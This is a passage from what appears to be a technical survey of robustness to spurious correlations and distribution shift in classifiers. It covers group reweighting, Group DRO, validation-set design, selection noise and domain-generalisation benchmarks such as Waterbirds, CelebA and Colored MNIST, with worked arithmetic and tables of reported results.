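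Suppose two cameras supply the training data, and the background matches the label in 80% of images from camera A and 90% from camera B. A rule that uses the animal's shape is right 75% of the time with either camera. Group DRO with the cameras as groups selects a rule that uses the background, because its worst-group error is 20% and the shape rule's is 25%. In any mixture of the two cameras, the background matches the label between 80% and 90% of the time. A new camera where it matches 10% of the time is outside this range, and the background rule is wrong on 90% of its images.

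Redrawing the groups would help in this case. Both cameras supply some images whose background does not match the label. If the matching and non-matching images form separate groups, mixtures of the two groups cover every match rate from 0% to 100%, and Group DRO selects the shape rule. Redrawing the groups cannot help if the data contain no non-matching images.

Another method, which Jo and colleagues attribute to a 2021 paper by Krueger and colleagues, extrapolates beyond the hull by allowing negative weights. To reach the new camera's 10%, the weights would have to be 8 on camera A and −7 on camera B. If the loss estimates for the two cameras were equally precise, the variance of the combined estimate would be 113 times that of either one. The extrapolation also assumes that the new camera differs from the old ones only along the line between them.

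### What rebalancing achieves for each type of shift

The 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues tested how far these limits matter in practice. It compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and required more than 10,000 trained models. Besides spurious correlations, Yang and colleagues distinguish three types of shift:

- Under class imbalance, some labels are much rarer in training than in the test.
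- Under attribute imbalance, some attribute values are much rarer in training.
- In attribute generalisation, some attribute values occur only in the test.

They classified each dataset by its dominant type and trained the network in two parts, the layers that compute features and the final classifier, each on either ordinary or balanced data. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

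| Dominant shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attribute values | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The first two rows agree with the earlier evidence on last-layer retraining, since ordinary features were good enough and the classifier needed correcting. But these figures appear to come from the benchmark's default setting, which supplies no attribute labels. If so, "balanced" means equally common classes, not equally common groups. Balancing the classes is the obvious fix for class imbalance, and it can also partly correct a spurious correlation, as in the earlier CelebA example. It does not directly change the proportions of attributes, so the zero for attribute imbalance does not show that balancing by attribute would fail.

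Reweighting cannot balance groups whose attribute values never appear in training, even with perfect labels, because there are no examples to reweight. Three of the datasets have test groups that are absent from training. On these, ERM's worst-group accuracy averages 46.5%, and the best method in the main results, which retrains the classifier with class weights, averages 48.0%. On some of the datasets, differences of this size are within the variation between runs. By contrast, on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with strong class imbalance, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%.

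Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy. Pretraining can expose a network to objects and settings missing from the task's training set, which reweighting cannot do.

### Creating the missing examples

Later work has also tried to supply the missing examples directly. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compare Group DRO and deep feature reweighting with methods that draw on explanations of a network's decisions. They used little data and very strong spurious correlations. The most consistent method in their comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which works as follows:

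1. Train a network on the biased data.
2. For each training image, use an image generator to make a small, realistic change that reverses the network's prediction.
3. Ask a teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model, whether the correct label has really changed.
4. If it has not, add the altered image to the training set with its original label. Discard the other altered images.
5. Retrain the network, and repeat if necessary.

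Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water and the network relies on the background. The generator can then reverse a prediction by replacing the water with land. The teacher still labels the image as a waterbird, which adds the first waterbird on land to the training set. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting cannot work from the original training set because they need examples of every group.

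Delzer and Bender cite a 2023 paper, with Bender as lead author, as evidence that the method works even when the smallest groups are empty. Their own comparison does not test this, because they kept a few examples in every group so that Group DRO and deep feature reweighting could run. Bender also helped develop the method that performed best, which is another reason to wait for independent tests.

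Delzer and Bender tried to label groups automatically by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each decision. The method worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. The validation data also had too few rare examples to choose settings reliably.

These results are compatible with the near-zero gains that Yang and colleagues found for unseen attribute values. Unlike rebalancing, counterfactual distillation adds information from outside the training set, through the generator and the teacher. It can therefore fill only gaps that the generator can depict and the teacher can judge. A generator trained on the same biased images may never produce a convincing waterbird on land, and the teacher cannot make up for that.

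## Tuning on a validation set that stands in for deployment

Just Train Twice and CVaR DRO train without group labels, but in most of the comparisons above, researchers chose the methods' hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Such a validation set can supply the knowledge about deployment that the training algorithm is supposed to work without.

### The value of group labels in validation

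Idrissi and colleagues measured how much the seven methods in their 2021 comparison depended on these labels. They repeated the selection, this time using average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table compares the resulting worst-group test accuracies with the earlier ones, again averaged over four datasets.

| Method | Group labels in training | Selection by worst-group accuracy | Selection by average accuracy | Loss |
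|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 points |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 points |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 points |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 points |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 points |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 points |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 points |

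ERM with group labels only in validation (73.5%) beats every method that has them only in training (at most 68.4%). The validation sets are also smaller than the training sets, so fewer examples need labels. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because anyone with group labels on the training set could hold out some of that data and select by worst-group accuracy, but it does show that the labels are most useful in validation. The choice of selection rule can also reverse a ranking, as Just Train Twice leads ERM by 0.6 points under one rule and trails it by 3.5 under the other.

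Average accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing settings because rare groups hardly affect it. Blond men make up 182 of the 19,867 validation images in CelebA, so a model that gets all of them wrong loses only 0.9 points of average accuracy. Settings that improve accuracy on blond men usually lose more than that on the other groups. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, Just Train Twice had an average accuracy of 88.0% and ERM had 95.6%, so a practitioner who selects by average accuracy would reject the settings that make Just Train Twice useful.

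Liu and colleagues tested this in 2021 on three methods that need no group labels in training. The table gives each method's worst-group test accuracy after tuning for each kind of validation accuracy.

| | Waterbirds: tuned for average | Waterbirds: tuned for worst group | CelebA: tuned for average | CelebA: tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
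| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for the average, all three methods did worse than ERM tuned for the worst group, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Just Train Twice becomes plain ERM when $\lambda=1$, so a good selection rule should rarely leave it below ERM. Tuning for the average typically led to a weaker L2 penalty and more training epochs, which both reduce the effect of reweighting.

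Researchers still use group labels to select models in more recent work. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compare their method with 19 others. They list several of these, including ERM, as using group labels in neither training nor validation. But they used group labels to choose the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, so that all methods had the same advantage. This makes the comparison fair, but a user without group labels should not expect the same accuracies.

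Using group labels for model selection can make a large difference. Many of the figures that Park and colleagues report come from the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, in the setting where group labels are available. Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% on CelebA in that setting and 48.3% in the setting without any group labels. The training algorithm ignores group labels in both, so model selection probably accounts for most of the gap, although the 70.0% has a standard deviation of 10.2 points. For ERM, the two figures are 62.6% and 57.6%. By comparison, Park and colleagues' new method beats the best of the others by 0.2 points on Waterbirds and ties with it on CelebA.

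A bad choice of settings can lower worst-group accuracy even more. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained over 5,000 models on five image datasets. They report that accuracy can fall by more than 70 points, even when all the candidate settings come from carefully chosen ranges. They too tuned every method on group-labelled validation data. For methods that infer groups, they propose scoring the inferred groups directly instead of training a final model on each candidate grouping, which reduces the computation needed for tuning by a factor of about 100. Scoring a grouping presumably still requires some examples whose true groups are known.

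### The Waterbirds validation split

Even without group labels, a validation set can carry information about deployment through its group proportions. In the published Waterbirds validation set, unlike in the training set, the background does not help predict the bird. *SwordBench* (2026) and *ExMap* (2024) both report that the validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background.

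The test set has the same balance, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the images in both sets. Anyone who tunes on the published validation set is therefore using almost exactly the group proportions of the test set.

Tuning on this split helps even someone who has only the bird labels, because a network that relies on the background loses a lot of average accuracy on it. The images alone also provide some evidence of the shift, since land backgrounds make up 74% of the training set but 50% of the validation set. Tuning a method on this split therefore uses evidence that the background will stop being useful, even if the method uses no group labels.

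*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) instead uses a version of the dataset whose validation set keeps the training correlation. This set also has 1,199 images, but 898 are landbirds on land, 47 are landbirds on water, 241 are waterbirds on water and 13 are waterbirds on land. That is much closer to what a practitioner would get by setting aside a random part of the training data.

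The next table shows how the two splits can lead to different choices of model. The first model is the ERM network of Liu and colleagues, whose test accuracies were 99.3% for landbirds on land, 73.3% for landbirds on water, 96.3% for waterbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. The second is a made-up model that relies less on the background, with accuracies of 94%, 88%, 92% and 87% in the same order. Worst-class accuracy is the lower of the landbird and waterbird accuracies, and computing it requires only the bird labels.

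| Selection criterion | ERM network | Made-up model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, published split | 85.9% | 90.7% | Made-up model |
| Average accuracy, correlated split | 97.4% | 93.3% | ERM network |
| Worst-class accuracy, published split | 84.5% | 89.5% | Made-up model |
| Worst-class accuracy, correlated split | 95.1% | 91.7% | ERM network |
| Worst-group accuracy, either split | 72.6% | 87.0% | Made-up model |

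On the published split, all three criteria select the model with better worst-group performance, but on the correlated split, only the criterion that uses group labels does. Good results on the published split are therefore weak evidence that a criterion that doesn't use group labels would work with a validation set drawn at random from the training data.

Coloured handwritten digits are a more extreme case. In the version that Park and colleagues use, 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that recognises every digit matches the label 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in at least 80% of the training images, 50% of the validation images and 10% of the test images. If the validation set were drawn like the training set, a model that relied only on colour would score at least 80% and beat the digit model. On the actual validation set it would score only 50%, so choosing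 the model with the highest validation accuracy favours the digit model, without any colour labels.

In *Avoiding Spurious Correlations: Bridging Theory and Practice* (2021), Nguyen and colleagues similarly criticized unrealistic validation sets and varied the shift in the validation data to see how it affected different methods. A method's results should come with a description of its validation set, since a method described as using "no group labels" may have been tuned on a random split of the training data or on a set balanced by group.

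### Selection criteria without group labels

Someone without group labels has better criteria available than average accuracy, the most obvious one. In 2023 Yang and colleagues compared six rules for deciding when to stop training. They applied each rule to models trained by many methods and compared the result with oracle selection, which picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy, using information a real user would not have. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy each rule lost relative to oracle selection.

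| Rule for stopping | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Highest worst-class F1 score | 13.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Highest AUROC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

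Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the class accuracies. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its examples that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right. AUROC measures how well the model's scores rank examples of one class above those of another, regardless of the threshold used to turn scores into labels.

The three best rules all treat the classes equally. This helps most on CheXpert, a class-imbalanced X-ray dataset where a model can have high overall accuracy while missing much of the rarer class. Yang and colleagues do not count MetaShift, a dataset of cat and dog pictures with indoor or outdoor backgrounds as the spurious feature, as class-imbalanced. Selecting by overall accuracy there lost only 0.4 points more than selecting by worst-class accuracy. Much of the rules' success therefore probably comes from class imbalance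 in the benchmarks, where the worst group is usually part of the rarer class.

The losses also varied widely across models. On CelebA, the average loss was 5.0 points with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so some models lost much more. The comparison covers only the choice of stopping point, and its six datasets do not include Waterbirds or MultiNLI. In a separate comparison from the same benchmark, which also covered the choice of settings, selecting by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy led to an average loss of less than 2 points.

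A class accuracy is itself an average over groups, which explains when worst-class accuracy has to fail. Let $A$ be the accuracy on a class, $a$ the accuracy on one of its groups, and $v$ that group's share of the class in the validation set. At best, the model is right on every other example of the class, so $A\le va+(1-v)$ and therefore

$$a\ge 1-\frac{1-A}{v}.$$

A class accuracy of 90% guarantees at least 80% accuracy on a group that makes up half the class, but if the group makes up only 5% of the class, its accuracy can be zero even when class accuracy is 95%.

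Blond men make up 6% of the blond people in the CelebA validation set. In Liu and colleagues' 2021 results, ERM correctly classified 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women in the test set, which gives 86.6% accuracy on the blond class at the validation proportions. A gain of 1 point for blond women outweighs a loss of up to about 16 points for blond men, so a gain of about 3 points would hide a fall to zero accuracy on blond men. Worst-class accuracy still works fairly well on CelebA, probably because a network that predicts "blond" more readily does better on both groups.

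Worst-class accuracy fails as a selection criterion when each class has its own spurious majority and the validation set keeps the training proportions. On the correlated Waterbirds split, a rule that uses only the background is right on 95.0% of landbirds and 94.9% of waterbirds, so its worst-class accuracy is 94.9%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would favor this rule over a model that is right 90% of the time in every group. Balanced accuracy, the gap between class accuracies, and any other criterion based on class accuracies have the same problem, because errors on the minority groups are too small a part of each class.

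### Inferring groups for validation

Another approach is to infer groups in the validation set and select the model that performs best on its worst group. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) trains a "splitter" that takes an image's features and label and learns to divide the data so that a classifier trained on one part does badly on the other. On Waterbirds, this would ideally separate images where the background matches the bird from those where it does not. The method divides both the training and validation sets this way. However, it used the published Waterbirds validation set, where half of the images break the correlation between bird and background, far more than in a random part of the training data.

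In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023), Tsirigotis and colleagues propose a way to train and validate without group labels. They use a network pretrained by self-supervised learning, which learns features from images without labels, to estimate which spurious feature each example has. They then use these estimates in the training loss for logit adjustment, a correction to the class scores that offsets how often each class occurs with each estimated feature. The estimates also help choose the model. On five datasets, the method did better than earlier ones that use no group labels at all, and about as well as those that use them in validation. *Boosting worst-group accuracy without group annotations* (Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang, 2021) also avoids group labels in both training and validation.

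These methods replace group labels with an assumption about which features are spurious, for example that they are the ones a simple classifier learns most easily. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred groups will mix examples that follow the spurious correlation with examples that break it, and the model may appear to do well on every inferred group while doing badly on a real one. Tsirigotis and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks differ from real situations, where nobody knows which combinations of features are rare. A practitioner could partly check the inferred groups by labelling even a few dozen examples by hand.

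### Selection noise

Group labels do not help much if the rarest group is too small to measure. If a model is right on a share $a$ of all the possible images from a group, its accuracy on $n$ of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For an accuracy of 85% on the 133 waterbirds on land in the published validation set, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{133}}\approx 0.031,$$

or 3.1 points.

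When many settings are compared, the highest validation score is usually due partly to luck. Suppose a practitioner tries 50 settings, as Idrissi and colleagues did for each method, and all 50 have a true accuracy of 85%. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the settings made independent errors, the best would therefore score around 92%, about 7 points above its true accuracy.

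The errors are not independent, because every setting faces the same images and some of those are hard for all of them. Write the score of setting $j$ as

$$s_j=a+\sigma\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_j\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error, $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two settings, and $Z_0,Z_1,\dots,Z_{50}$ are independent standard normal variables. The shared term $Z_0$ raises or lowers all the scores together and does not affect which is highest. The expected excess of the best score is then $2.25\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is 4.9 points for $\rho=0.5$ and 3.1 points for $\rho=0.8$. The number of candidates also matters. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues chose among up to 360 epochs for each setting, although neighbouring epochs give very similar models.

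Taking the minimum over groups adds an opposite, downward bias. If a model's true accuracy is 85% on each of two groups of 133 images, the lower of its two measured accuracies is on average 1.7 points too low. The reported worst-group accuracy of a selected model can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how many settings were tried and how many groups are weak.

If all the settings are equally good, picking the highest-scoring one only inflates the reported score. If they differ, noise can lead to a worse choice. Suppose two models differ in correctness on 20 of the 133 images, with the first right on 12 and the second on 8. The gap between them is 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so it is very weak evidence that the first model is better.

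Settings that do well on validation can still differ widely in worst-group test accuracy. In the 2021 experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, this accuracy ranged from 79.4% to 85.6% on Waterbirds across the five ERM settings with the best validation results, but only from 87.9% to 89.1% across the top five for group subsampling. For class reweighting on CivilComments, the range was 52.6% to 68.3%. Methods that used group labels in training generally had narrower ranges, so a poor choice of settings reduces their accuracy less.

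Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice by worst-group accuracy on the full validation set and on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of it.

| Size of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

In the paper's results, the drop at one twentieth of the validation set occurs on Waterbirds, although the caption attributes it to CelebA. A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images, with six or seven waterbirds on land, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by about 15 points. The same fraction of CelebA has only about nine blond men, yet the settings chosen were as good as before. A few examples can be enough when one setting is much better than the rest, but one successful run doesn't show that such a small set is safe.

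The correlated Waterbirds split has the same weakness even at full size. With only 13 waterbirds on land, each image changes the group's accuracy by 7.7 points. A model with a true accuracy of 85% has a 12% chance of getting all 13 right, so about six of 50 equally good settings would reach 100% on this group by luck. The practitioner must then choose between a group-free criterion that ignores the rare group and a worst-group criterion that is mostly noise. The best solution is to collect more examples of that group. About 320 images would give a standard error of 2 points at 85% accuracy.

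### A procedure for tuning and reporting

These problems suggest the following order of work.

1. Choose the selection criterion before training anything, and write down what it assumes about deployment. If the group shares in deployment are known, use the average accuracy under those shares. If they are not but group labels are available, use worst-group accuracy or an average under a chosen mixture. Without group labels, use worst-class or balanced accuracy, and check whether a spurious feature could be common within every class.
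2. Divide the labelled held-out data into a tuning set and a final test set, with examples of every group in both. Count the examples of the rarest group in each part and work out the standard error. If it is larger than the differences that matter, label or collect more of that group before comparing dozens of settings.
3. Limit the number of settings and record how many were tried. Train the best few again from new random starting points before making the final choice. Joshi and colleagues, for example, tried 16 random combinations of settings and trained the best three again with three random seeds each. This reduces luck from the training process, but not luck from the choice of validation images.
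4. Use the final test set once, after choosing the model. If the results lead to another round of tuning, the test set has become part of the validation data, and a new one is needed for an unbiased estimate.
5. Report the accuracy and standard error for each group, then the average accuracy under several plausible mixtures.

The last step matters because readers often cannot tell which mixture an "average accuracy" refers to. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) selects the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds, then reports an average test accuracy weighted by the group shares of the training set. This is common practice on that dataset, but the resulting average applies to a deployment where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, as in training. The table below applies several mixtures to the ERM network and the made-up model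 from earlier.

| Assumed deployment | ERM network | Made-up model |
|---|---|---|
| Same group shares as training | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Same group shares as the published validation set | 85.9% | 90.7% |
| All four groups equally common | 85.4% | 90.3% |
| Training class shares, 95% of birds on the "wrong" background | 74.4% | 88.1% |
| Only waterbirds on land | 72.6% | 87.0% |

If the class shares are the same as in training, the ERM network is the more accurate of the two when fewer than about 26% of birds appear on the "wrong" background. A user who can't estimate that percentage precisely may still know whether it is likely to be above or below 26%, which is enough to choose between the two models on average accuracy.

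## Choosing a model for a domain never seen

To compare models under several mixtures of groups, a practitioner needs held-out examples of every group. But a new hospital, a new camera or next year's records may differ from all earlier data in ways that no mixture of known groups reproduces. The practitioner then has labelled data from a few training domains and no data from the domain where the model will be used. In this problem, called domain generalisation, the choice of settings depends on an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones.

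### Three selection procedures

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of algorithms for domain generalisation, but they tuned them in different ways, and some did not report how. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and compared three such rules.

Pooled training-domain validation sets aside part of each training domain, combines these parts, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the combined set. It assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.

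Leave-one-domain-out validation simulates testing on a new domain. With $d$ training domains, the practitioner trains $d$ models for each candidate setting, leaving out a different domain each time, and tests each model on the domain left out of its training. The practitioner then uses the setting with the best average accuracy to train a final model on all $d$ domains. This procedure assumes that old and new domains come from the same distribution over domains, and that the goal is good average performance across that distribution. It requires $d$ times as many training runs for tuning, and it evaluates each setting using models trained on one fewer domain than the final model.

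Oracle selection keeps the model that does best on labelled data from the test domain, so it needs no assumption about how the domains are related. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept it as a valid benchmark and include it only to show what better selection might achieve. They evaluate on the test domain only once per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training.

Protocol names can be misleading. *DSP-Reg* (2026) uses "leave-one-domain-out" to mean that each domain takes a turn as the test domain, but the tuning uses validation data from the training domains.

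### ERM against eight other algorithms

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others with 20 random combinations of settings, and applied all three selection procedures to the results. They repeated the study three times with new random choices. The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains, averaged over the seven datasets. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain.

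| Algorithm | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO, with domains as groups | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Best of the nine | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three model-selection procedures, and Group DRO did worse than ERM under all of them. ERM also matched or beat the best published results, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, stronger data augmentation and more careful tuning. They do not claim that the other algorithms can never help.

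Most of pooled validation's advantage over leave-one-domain-out here comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST. Without it, ERM averages 69.5% with pooled validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out and 70.7% with the oracle. The oracle's largest advantage on natural photographs is on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wild animals photographed by cameras at different locations. ERM scores 52.7% there with oracle selection and 47.2% with pooled validation. So for a new camera, the candidates often included a better model than the one selected by validation on the old cameras.

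In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) questioned how much these scores measure generalisation from the training domains. They tested a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, on OfficeHome, which shows household objects in four visual styles. Retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training the whole network. With pretraining that used no labels, the figures were 43.4% and 57.3%. Much of the accuracy in the standard set-up therefore seems to come from the pretraining data, which may be one reason the algorithms score so similarly.

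Researchers still disagree about oracle selection. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses it, and so does *PEER pressure* (2025) for its main results. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends it as the more realistic choice, arguing that few practitioners would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the new domain. Many careful deployments do include such a check, but, as with deep feature reweighting, someone who has such data could also train on them, so a fair comparison should give every method that option. Yu and colleagues suggest scoring each chosen model on several test domains at once. Using three test domains instead of one cut the oracle's advantage from 1.26 to 0.72 points on one half of NICO++ and from 0.49 to 0.10 on the other.

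### Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, the set of red and green digits from the previous section, the task is to tell low digits from high ones. A rule that reads every shape correctly is right 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in deployment.

| Rule | Domain with 90% agreement | Domain with 80% agreement | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Deployment |
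|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Leave-one-domain-out does no better than pooling because the held-out domain has the same bias. A model that learns the colour rule scores 80% when the 80% domain is held out and 90% when the 90% domain is. Selecting by the worst training domain also fails, for the same reason Group DRO did in the earlier two-camera example. A model that uses both features still follows colour when they disagree, because colour is right more often in those cases.

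Experimental results match this arithmetic. In *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tuned twelve algorithms by pooled validation and got accuracies between 9.7% and 10.5% on the reversed domain, where random guessing would give 50%. When they used a criterion that also penalizes differences between the domains in the network's features, accuracy rose for nine of the twelve algorithms, but the best was only 15.6%.

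The figures from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz look less bad because they average over three choices of test domain, and the colour rule is reversed in only one of them.

| Colored MNIST, average over three test domains | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |

A model that scores 10% on the reversed domain and 73% on each of the other two would average 52%. When the training data include the reversed domain, colour has no consistent relation to the label, so networks can learn shape.

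Leave-one-domain-out validation probably gets its low scores when the link between colour and label reverses between the two training domains. Suppose colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one domain and 10% in the other. Each trial run trains on only one domain, so the network lacks the contrast it would need to learn to ignore colour. It learns the colour rule that works in that domain and scores 10% or 20% on the other. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the procedure favours settings that train badly.

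On this dataset, IRM leads ERM by 11.7 points with oracle selection but trails it slightly with pooled validation. A method can therefore produce the right model even when its user cannot identify it.

Most new domains are less adversarial. In *WOODS*, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) built three synthetic time-series datasets with the same 90%, 80% and 10% pattern, and ERM's accuracy fell to about 10% on all three. On their real datasets, the change of domain lowered ERM's accuracy from 75.1% to 62.8% for sleep recordings from a new machine, from 93.4% to 84.4% for movement data from a new phone or watch, and from 86.6% to 53.4% for sign language from a new signer. These losses are serious, but the best rule did not reverse in any of these real cases.

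Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give a way to separate the two kinds of change. Let $z$ be features that do not determine the label, with density $p$ in training and $q$ in the test domain. Let $\mathcal S$ contain the values of $z$ that occur on only one side and $\mathcal T$ those that occur on both. Diversity shift and correlation shift are then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

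In Colored MNIST, half the images are red and half are green in both the training and test data, so $D_{\text{div}}=0$ for colour. In training, 85% of red digits share one label, and at test only 10% have that label. The absolute differences over the two labels therefore sum to 1.5 for each colour, and $D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12(0.5\times1.5+0.5\times1.5)=0.75$. Moving from photographs to sketches is mostly diversity shift, as is moving to a new camera location in Terra Incognita. Ye and colleagues found that most algorithms beat ERM under at most one of the two kinds of shift. Their estimates require labelled data from both the training and test domains, so nobody can compute them for an unseen domain.

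### A separate validation domain

Another option is to reserve for validation a whole domain that matches neither the training data nor the deployment data. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) states the underlying assumption that models that do well on the reserved domain will also do well on the test domain. The two domains can differ as long as the models rank in the same order on both.

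On Colored MNIST, if colour agrees with the label in a share $v$ of the reserved domain, the colour rule scores $v$ there and the shape rule scores 75%. Any reserved domain with $v$ below 75% therefore leads to the right choice, the shape rule, even if $v$ is 70%, which is much closer to training than to deployment. If $v$ is above 75%, the reserved domain is no better than pooling.

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on hospital data. One task was to predict from the first 48 hours of intensive care whether a patient would die in hospital. They trained on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast of the United States, tested on the South, and reserved the hospitals with no recorded region. In some runs they added a false clue, a copy of the outcome with some entries flipped. With the strongest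 clue, the copy matched the outcome for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the reserved domain and 10% in the South. A second task used chest X-rays from four collections, with no added clue. The table gives ERM's AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Pooled validation | Reserved domain |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, clue right for 90% of training patients on average | 0.305 | 0.678 |
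| Deaths, clue right for 70% | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| Deaths, no clue | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| Eight findings on X-rays | 0.862 | 0.845 |

The reserved domain made a large difference only where Zhang and colleagues had placed it between training and test. Even there, the score of 0.678 is well below that of a model that never sees the clue. On the unaltered data, the reserved domain did not help, and the small losses are about as large as the variation between runs. The unaltered deaths task left little to gain, since models trained on data from the South did no better there than ERM trained without that data.

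Reserving a domain for validation also reduces the training data, and this comparison does not measure the effect of that loss. Both procedures trained on the same domains, so the 112,120 X-rays in the reserved collection went unused under pooled validation, although a practitioner who chose pooling would normally train on them too. With only three or four hospitals available, losing one from training may hurt performance more than better model selection improves it.

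Choosing a validation domain therefore means predicting how the data will change. Reserving the latest year makes sense if next year's data will differ from this year's as this year's did from earlier data. Someone with only one training domain can create a substitute validation domain by altering its images, which *PEER pressure* describes as an alternative to oracle tuning. This works only if the alterations resemble the changes that occur in deployment.

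### Whether accuracy on familiar data ranks models correctly

Pooled validation doesn't need a model to be equally accurate in the old and new domains. It only needs the better model on old data to be the better one on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this was often so. They plotted the accuracy of many models on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, for tasks that included object recognition, satellite images and wildlife photographs. After a standard rescaling of the accuracies, the points lay close to a straight line,

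$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on old data})+b,\qquad a>0,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. New data usually lowered accuracy, but the ranking of models mostly survived. The relation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2022) found cases, including Camelyon17, where models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. They argue that earlier studies could miss such cases by comparing too narrow a range of models. Ordinary training tends to produce models that rely on the same features, so Teney and colleagues trained models to differ from one another.

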